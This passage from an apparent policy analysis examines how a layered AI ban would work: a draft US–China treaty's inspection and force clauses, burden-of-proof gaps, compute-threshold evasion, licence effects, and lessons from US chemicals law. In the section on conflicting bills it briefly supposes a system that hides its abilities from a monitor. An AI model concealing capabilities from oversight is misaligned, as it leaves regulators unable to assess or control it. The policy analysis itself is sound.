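China could stop the process at step 3 by refusing its consent, because the draft doesn't exclude the accused from voting. If it excluded both the accuser and the accused, as the older treaties do, nobody on the two-member council would be left to vote. Governments outside the council have less protection. If the US and China both suspected Brazil, they could order an inspection there without a Brazilian vote, but Brazil couldn't have the US inspected without American consent.

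A member that can't get an inspection may still be able to use force. The draft lets any member take Protective Actions, without a vote, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is violating the treaty by working towards superintelligence, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting government must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It can decide for itself when to end the action, and other members agree not to retaliate against "measured" action. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but if consensus applies to that review too, the US or China could veto a finding against itself.

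The US would therefore need China's agreement to inspect the building but not to bomb it. The draft also presumes that unauthorised runs above its limits are attempts to build superintelligence. This makes force even easier to justify, because the US would need credible evidence only that the run was happening.

Scher and colleagues respond that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. They hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, and they think written limits on force are better than an unspoken threat. This is a fair defence of having such a clause, but a quick procedure helps little if the accused can block its result.

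The draft doesn't define "credible" or specify whether evidence for a strike must be stronger than information for an inspection. It requires consensus for "proactive" council decisions but doesn't make clear whether a finding of violation is one. It also doesn't specify what the council may infer if China misses the five-day deadline or vetoes the inspection. The US might treat the veto as a sign of guilt even though China might have refused to protect unrelated military secrets in the building. The draft provides no court to settle such a dispute.

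### Official talks in late 2026

The US and China are a long way from such a treaty. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

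Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained how that would work. The September announcements of the dialogue and the incident channel included no compute limits, inspection rights or deadline for answering a complaint.

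## Gaps and contradictions between the tiers, and how to repair them

After its positive test, there is a 30 per cent chance that System M can break into well-defended networks. Suppose the tests for its licence used weaker methods, so they don't change this estimate. The table applies a rule from each tier to System M.

| Tier | What someone must show | Result for System M |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The developer must show that the chance of danger is no more than 1 per cent | It stays forbidden |
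| Licence | The developer had to show, when it applied, that compute and test results were within the limits | It keeps its licence |
| Tripwire | The regulator must show that the chance of danger is above 50 per cent | It keeps running |

The law's results for System M are consistent with each other, though a critic could complain that they treat it as both too dangerous to allow and too safe to stop. Thirty per cent is more than 1 and less than 50, so one official could sign both the ban decision and the tripwire decision without changing their mind. The licence decision doesn't depend on the new estimate, because it rests on the compute account and the earlier tests.

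Courts accept this kind of split. In 1995 a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murdering his former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman. In 1997 a civil jury held him responsible for the deaths, and the families won $33.5 million. A juror who thought it 80 per cent likely that Simpson was the killer should have voted for him in the criminal trial and against him in the civil one. (The juries also heard different evidence, since Simpson testified only in the civil case.)

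A legislature still needs a reason to set different standards. By the threshold formula, a 1 per cent threshold is right only if letting a dangerous system run is 99 times as bad as stopping a safe one, and a 50 per cent threshold only if the two mistakes are equally bad. A legislature can use both if the ban concerns human extinction and the tripwire concerns hacked networks. It can't sensibly use both for System M's hacking ability unless it thinks that stopping a system people already use does 99 times as much harm as never allowing it. A law that used both without a reason would be badly designed, but not contradictory.

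The word "contradiction" is best kept for cases where two bodies make opposite binding findings on the same question, or where nobody could obey two orders at once. The first would happen if one body found that System M more likely than not can break into networks and another found that it more likely than not can't. A licence and a halt order don't contradict each other, because a licence only permits the developer to run the system, so the developer can comply with both by switching it off. By this test, most of the faults in a layered ban are gaps or bad incentives, though they could do as much damage as a contradiction.

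### When nobody can prove safety or danger

Under the thresholds used earlier, lifting the ban requires showing that the chance of danger is below 1 per cent, and a lasting stop requires showing that it is above 75 per cent. If the chance lies between the two, whoever has the burden of proof fails and the default stands. Two companies could own models with identical evidence, and one model would stay in storage for decades while the other ran in hospitals, because officials had put them in different tiers. This result tends to last, since whoever benefits from the default has little reason to pay for research that might overturn it.

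The legislature could narrow this gap by letting the regulator act on a possibility of danger, as some American pollution law already does. Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* describes an August 2026 ruling on two long-lasting industrial chemicals that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had listed as hazardous. The statute covers substances that "may" present substantial danger. The court read this as requiring a possibility of such danger, not a certainty, but said the risk must be "serious and real, not hypothesized". Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, traces the agency's power to regulate under uncertainty to Ethyl Corp. v. EPA, a ruling on lead in petrol 50 years earlier.

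System M's positive test would probably count as a serious and real risk. But on the figures used earlier, a regulator who halts every system with such a result will stop 95 harmless systems for every 40 dangerous ones. The word "may" also leaves the judges to decide how small a chance is enough. And the chemicals ruling is easier to accept because a listing mainly makes companies report spills and pay to clean up contaminated sites, without taking the chemical off the market.

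A milder repair would replace the permanent default with a temporary one. System M could keep running for six months without network access while the developer and the regulator shared the cost of better tests. This gives both sides a reason to look for evidence. But the tests may be inconclusive, so the legislature would still have to specify what happens when the six months end.

### Why a developer might prefer not to test

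A developer who doesn't have to prove anything can only lose by running a test. In the worked example, 135 of every 1,000 systems test positive. If a positive result leads to an interim halt that costs the developer $20 million, the expected loss from testing is $2.7 million (0.135 × $20 million), on top of the price of the test. The expected loss is larger for developers with more reason to test. One that privately thinks there is an even chance that its model is dangerous faces a 45 per cent chance of a positive result (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), and so an expected loss of $9 million.

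One repair is to make tests compulsory. The law would name the abilities to test for, require a test before release and after major changes, and have developers register their tests as licence applicants would. This would produce the missing evidence, but harmless developers would have to pay for tests too. A fixed list of tests also goes out of date, and officials may be slow to add abilities nobody foresaw.

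A less demanding option is the adverse inference, a rule that lets a decision-maker assume that evidence a party failed to produce would have counted against that party. In the English case Armory v Delamirie (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. Because the goldsmith never produced the stones, the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality and to set damages accordingly.

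Modern American courts are more cautious about lost computer records. Since 2015, a federal judge has been able to tell jurors to presume that such records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep the other side from using them. A developer that deleted its logs the night before an inspection could fall under this rule. But a developer that never ran a test has destroyed nothing, so an AI law would have to create a duty to test before anyone could infer anything from missing results.

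A fair inference may also be too weak to decide the case. Suppose 60 per cent of developers with dangerous systems would refuse a requested test, and so would 20 per cent of those with safe ones, perhaps to protect trade secrets. If the chance of danger was 5 per cent before the refusal, it is now (0.05 × 0.6)/(0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 14 per cent. That might support an interim halt, but it is far from proof of danger, so a law that treated the refusal as proof would be penalising the developer for refusing.

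Compulsory tests are therefore the better main rule, with adverse inferences as a backup when a developer refuses a particular affordable test or can't account for its records. Even then, courts shouldn't draw the inference in criminal trials, where an accused person's silence is no evidence of guilt. The drawback of using both rules is that officials have to design good tests in advance, because a developer shouldn't lose a case for failing to run a test that nobody had asked for.

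### The licence as a shield

Suppose System M's developer gets its licence in March and the positive test arrives in June. The developer replies that the licensing authority has already examined the system's abilities, so no other official should reopen the question. The Administrative Procedure Act gives this argument some support, because an agency that wants to suspend a licence must usually first give the holder written notice and a chance to comply. The agency can skip this step if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it, but a developer could spend weeks disputing whether an exception applies.

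A single clause can determine how far an approval protects its holder. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a heart catheter blocked an injured patient's state-law claims. A year later, in Wyeth v. Levine, the court let a musician who had lost her arm after being injected with a nausea drug keep her damages, although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. Congress had included a clause overriding certain state requirements in the law on medical devices but not in the law on prescription drugs. These cases concerned damages, but judges would probably look for similar clues in an AI statute that left the effect of a licence unclear.

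The repair is to state that a licence records compliance on the day of the decision and is no defence to a halt. The licensing tests would still count as evidence, which the developer could present to whoever decides on the halt. If they had been as good as the June test and independent of it, a clean result would lower the chance of danger from 30 per cent to about 9 per cent. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, comes close to this rule. Its emergency power depends on whether a listed incident has happened, and the bill makes no exception for systems that another agency has approved.

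A licence is worth less if an official can halt the licensed system at short notice. Lenders will charge more for loans that depend on the licence, and a hospital may hesitate to build its records system around the model. The government could compensate licensees whose halted systems turn out to be safe. However, a regulator that paid from its own budget would have a reason not to order halts, so the money should come from somewhere else, such as licence fees.

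### A small change in compute

Two per cent more compute would take System M over a 10^25 compute threshold and could move the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. Suppose the regulator must show a 75 per cent chance of danger to stop a system below the threshold, while the developer must show a 95 per cent chance of safety to run one above it. If System M has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, it can run below the threshold but not above it, even though the extra compute has almost no effect on how dangerous it is.

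A difference that large gives developers a reason to cheat. One company could train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and sell it to an affiliate, which trains it with another 6 × 10^24. Each would report a figure well below the cap, although the finished model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 in total. A developer could also leave out the compute that generated its training data, or build one product from ten smaller models that share the work.

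American banking law deals with a similar trick. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people began splitting their deposits, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. An AI law could likewise forbid splitting a training run to stay under the cap. It could also require anyone who continues training a model to add their operations to the total already used to train it. This second rule would burden honest buyers, especially small companies that adapt free models whose makers published no compute records. The rule against splitting would require proof of purpose, and a company can usually find an engineering reason for training in stages.

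Neither rule removes the cliff. To do that, the standard of proof would have to rise gradually with compute. For example, the law could require a 25 per cent chance of safety at 5 × 10^24 operations and add 35 percentage points for each doubling, up to 95 per cent at 2 × 10^25. (The 25 per cent figure restates the regulator's 75 per cent standard for danger.)

| Training compute | Rule with a cliff at 10^25 | Gradual rule |
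|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 25% chance of safety | 25% |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 25% | 59.5% |
| 1.01 × 10^25 | 95% | 60.5% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 95% | 95% |

Under the gradual rule, System M, with a 70 per cent chance of safety, can run on either side of the old line. A developer who hid a tenth of its compute would lower its standard by only about five points. But the rule loses the main advantage of a compute cap, which officials can apply by checking records. They would need to estimate the probability of danger for every system in the range, and it is doubtful that any official can tell 59.5 per cent from 60.5. A rule with a few steps would be easier to use, though each step would bring back a smaller jump in the standard.

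### Proof of safety to lift the ban, proof of guilt to convict

Suppose a company secretly trains a system that has a 60 per cent chance of being superintelligent. The company could never have persuaded anyone to lift the ban. Yet a jury that shared the 60 per cent estimate would have to acquit its directors, because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system is superintelligent. Congress can't avoid this by making the accused prove that it is not, because under In re Winship (1970) the Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime. The long sentences in the Sanders–Casar bill would therefore be a weaker deterrent when it is hard to prove what a system is.

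Legislators can avoid this problem with the narrower offence suggested earlier, training without a licence, applied to any model above 10^25 operations. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* goes further and argues for strict liability, so that prosecutors would not have to prove intent or carelessness. It cites US export controls, under which it says supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence regardless of intent. That is true of civil fines, but prosecutors seeking a prison sentence must prove that the exporter acted wilfully.

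American judges dislike long prison sentences without proof of a guilty mind. In Staples v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man could not be guilty of possessing an unregistered machine gun unless he knew that his rifle could fire automatically. Congress can remove that requirement with clear words, but engineers could then face prison for an honest mistake in estimating compute. A better offence would require proof that the developer knew roughly how much compute it was using, which its budget and emails would often show.

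Even measurable facts have margins of error. If investigators can estimate a run's compute only to within a standard error of 5 per cent, the estimate must be about 9 per cent above the cap before they can be 95 per cent sure that the run exceeded it. A bigger problem is that the offence depends on how much compute was used, regardless of how dangerous the model is. A person would go to prison for training a huge weather model but not for building a small model that designs viruses.

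Civil orders avoid some of this difficulty. A court could order a company to stop work on a system if it was more likely than not superintelligent, and the 60 per cent estimate would be enough. If the directors ignored the order, prosecutors could charge them with criminal contempt. They would then have to prove that the directors wilfully disobeyed a clear order, but not that the system was superintelligent. However, a court can issue the order only after someone has found the project, and a company risks little by trying if the worst it faces at first is an order to stop. Civil orders would work best alongside a criminal offence of training above the cap without a licence.

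### When two authorities disagree

If the licensing authority and the tripwire regulator both have to decide whether System M can break into networks, they may reach opposite conclusions. Often this is harmless. The licensing authority may have decided in March, before the positive test, and been right on the evidence it had. Or the regulator may have found only reasonable suspicion, which is compatible with the system probably being safe. The findings contradict each other if both are binding at the same time, answer the same question and use the same standard.

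The two authorities would often disagree if the question were hard. Suppose each gets the answer right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. They would then disagree about 32 per cent of systems (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The law needs a rule for these cases, and each possible rule would produce a different pattern of errors.

| Rule | Dangerous systems left running | Safe systems halted |
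|---|---|---|
| Halt if either authority finds danger | 4% | 36% |
| Halt only if both find danger | 36% | 4% |
| One authority decides for both | 20% | 20% |

If one panel decides the shared question and its answer binds both authorities, the contradiction disappears. An interim halt could stay in force until the panel decides, and the panel would have a deadline. But nobody would catch the panel's mistakes, and a company that wanted to influence the outcome would need to influence only one body. An appeal court could review the panel's decisions, but this would add delay.

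A dispute over fluoride shows how long the delay can be. In 2016 campaigners petitioned the EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. The agency refused because it thought their case was too weak. They sued, and in 2024 a federal court in California, applying the "more likely than not" standard, found that typical fluoride levels pose an unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In May 2026 an appeals court set that decision aside. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes that the judges didn't decide whether fluoride is an unreasonable risk. The appeals system kept the agency and the trial court from binding everyone to opposite answers, but ten years after the petition there was still no final answer.

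Two bills before Congress could produce conflicting orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights. The other bill would have a new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office. If both became law, a company whose system hid its abilities from a monitor and then turned out to be superintelligent could be required both to keep the weights and to destroy them.

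A court would probably try to reconcile the two laws by letting investigators finish before anyone destroyed the weights. Congress could settle this in advance by having the government take custody of the only copy until the investigation ends. The government would then have to protect the banned weights from spies and from officials who would like to use them.

### US chemicals law since 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act also treated existing and new products differently, and Stephenson (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Chemical Regulation*, written for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA began its reviews in 1979. Companies could keep selling them unless EPA showed an unreasonable risk, a burden of proof much like the one in the tripwire tier.

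The agency also had to justify asking for evidence. Before it could require a company to test a chemical, it had to find that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or was made in large quantities and might lead to substantial exposure. A rule requiring tests could take two to ten years to complete. By 2009 EPA had required tests for only about 200 chemicals. GAO's earlier report, *Toxic Substances Control Act*, found that the agency had reviewed about 2 per cent of the original 62,000 chemicals in almost 18 years.

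New chemicals faced a check that looked more like licensing. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before production and hand over any test data it had, but it didn't have to create any. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Stephenson reported that 85 per cent of the notices contained no health or safety results. EPA could restrict a chemical because the evidence was insufficient, but it rarely used its power to get more evidence. It mostly predicted a chemical's effects from those of similar molecules. The company's plans generally didn't bind it either. It could produce far more than it had estimated in its notice without filing another, which is a good reason to write an AI developer's training plan into its licence.

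By 2009 EPA had restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under the Act. Its largest attempt concerned asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer. EPA spent ten years and reviewed more than 100 studies before banning almost all asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued future benefits, and cost roughly $450 million to $800 million.

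A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos was toxic. But he reasoned that because the Act required EPA to use the "least burdensome" adequate restriction, EPA could justify a ban only by showing that labels, workplace controls and every other milder measure would fail. EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation. The court also objected that EPA had counted lives saved only until 2000, then relied on uncounted later ones to justify very high costs. For asbestos pipe, the counted benefit was about three lives saved, at $43 million to $76 million each.

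Under the judgment's reasoning, adding exemptions to a broad AI ban might not reduce what the regulator has to prove. EPA had argued that it could ban products with no substitute because manufacturers could apply for a waiver. Smith replied that the waiver shifted the burden of proof to the manufacturer, and that EPA could not use it to lighten its own. A court might give the same answer to an AI regulator that halted every model of a certain size and invited developers to apply for exceptions. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement that an order be "proportionate" could raise a similar problem if judges took it to mean that officials must first explain why suspending a few accounts wouldn't be enough.

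After the ruling, the 1989 rule banned only new uses of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. Most products already on the market could stay there. By 2009 the agency had not completed another ban or restriction on an existing chemical, and Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter. The European Union took the opposite approach in 2006, requiring its companies to supply safety data and to get permission to use the most worrying substances.

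Congress amended the American Act in 2016. The changes repaired several of the faults that a layered AI ban would have.

| Question | 1976 Act | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Must EPA review existing chemicals? | It has no general duty or timetable | It must, with priorities and deadlines |
| When can EPA require tests? | After findings about risk or exposure, by making a rule | By a direct order, when it needs the data for a review |
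| What must EPA show to restrict an existing chemical? | A risk that is unreasonable after weighing costs, and that no milder measure is adequate | A risk that is unreasonable without weighing costs, which still matter in choosing the restriction |
| What if evidence on a new chemical is insufficient? | The company may start unless EPA acts | EPA must say so and restrict the chemical as needed |

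EPA can no longer let a new chemical through by doing nothing. As the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in a case about plastic containers, EPA must find that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk, that it probably doesn't, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. But the case showed that the boundary between new and existing still matters. EPA had classed a company's method of treating the containers with fluorine as a "significant new use", which would have let it act quickly, but the company had been using the method for 40 years. According to Goldberg Segalla's *Fifth Circuit Tells EPA 40-Year-Old Fluorination Process Isn’t New*, the court ruled that EPA must use the slower route for existing uses, which requires it to analyze costs and benefits.

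The reform's results in court have been mixed. In 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the most common type of asbestos. Chemical companies' trade associations sued because they thought the ban went too far, and a steelworkers' union and health groups sued because they thought it didn't go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had also decided the 1991 case, dismissed all their challenges. Challengers must prove they have standing, meaning a right to sue based on a real injury, and Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that none of them had it. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, explains that the trade associations had not shown which companies were members when they sued, and the union had not named a single exposed worker. The ban therefore survived without the court considering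 whether EPA's evidence was good enough.

Two months earlier, the same court had struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. The rule banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and set strict limits on the rest. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the judges required proof of unreasonable risk for each use, but EPA had assessed the chemical as a whole. They also found too little support for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, points out that the Act requires "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts apply to most agency rules. The 2016 reform removed the duty to choose the least burdensome restriction but kept that test.

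EPA had also told the court in May 2025, after a change of president, that it would no longer support two positions in its earlier brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). A tripwire law has the same weakness if only the regulator can prove danger, because a government that doesn't want a system halted can let the case fail. Congress could let outsiders bring the case instead, as it did for fluoride, though they would need access to the developer's records and would have to prove standing.

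An AI law that exempted existing models would repeat the 1976 Act's most damaging choice, because the most widely used models would face the lightest burden. The result might still be better than it was for chemicals, for two reasons. First, developers replace most models within a few years, whereas asbestos pipes stay in the ground for decades. People can, however, keep using a downloadable model for as long as they like. Second, the regulator would have far fewer products to review. EPA started with 62,000 chemicals and never caught up, but few companies can afford training runs near the proposed thresholds, so an AI regulator could plausibly examine every large model already in use before its exemption ran out.
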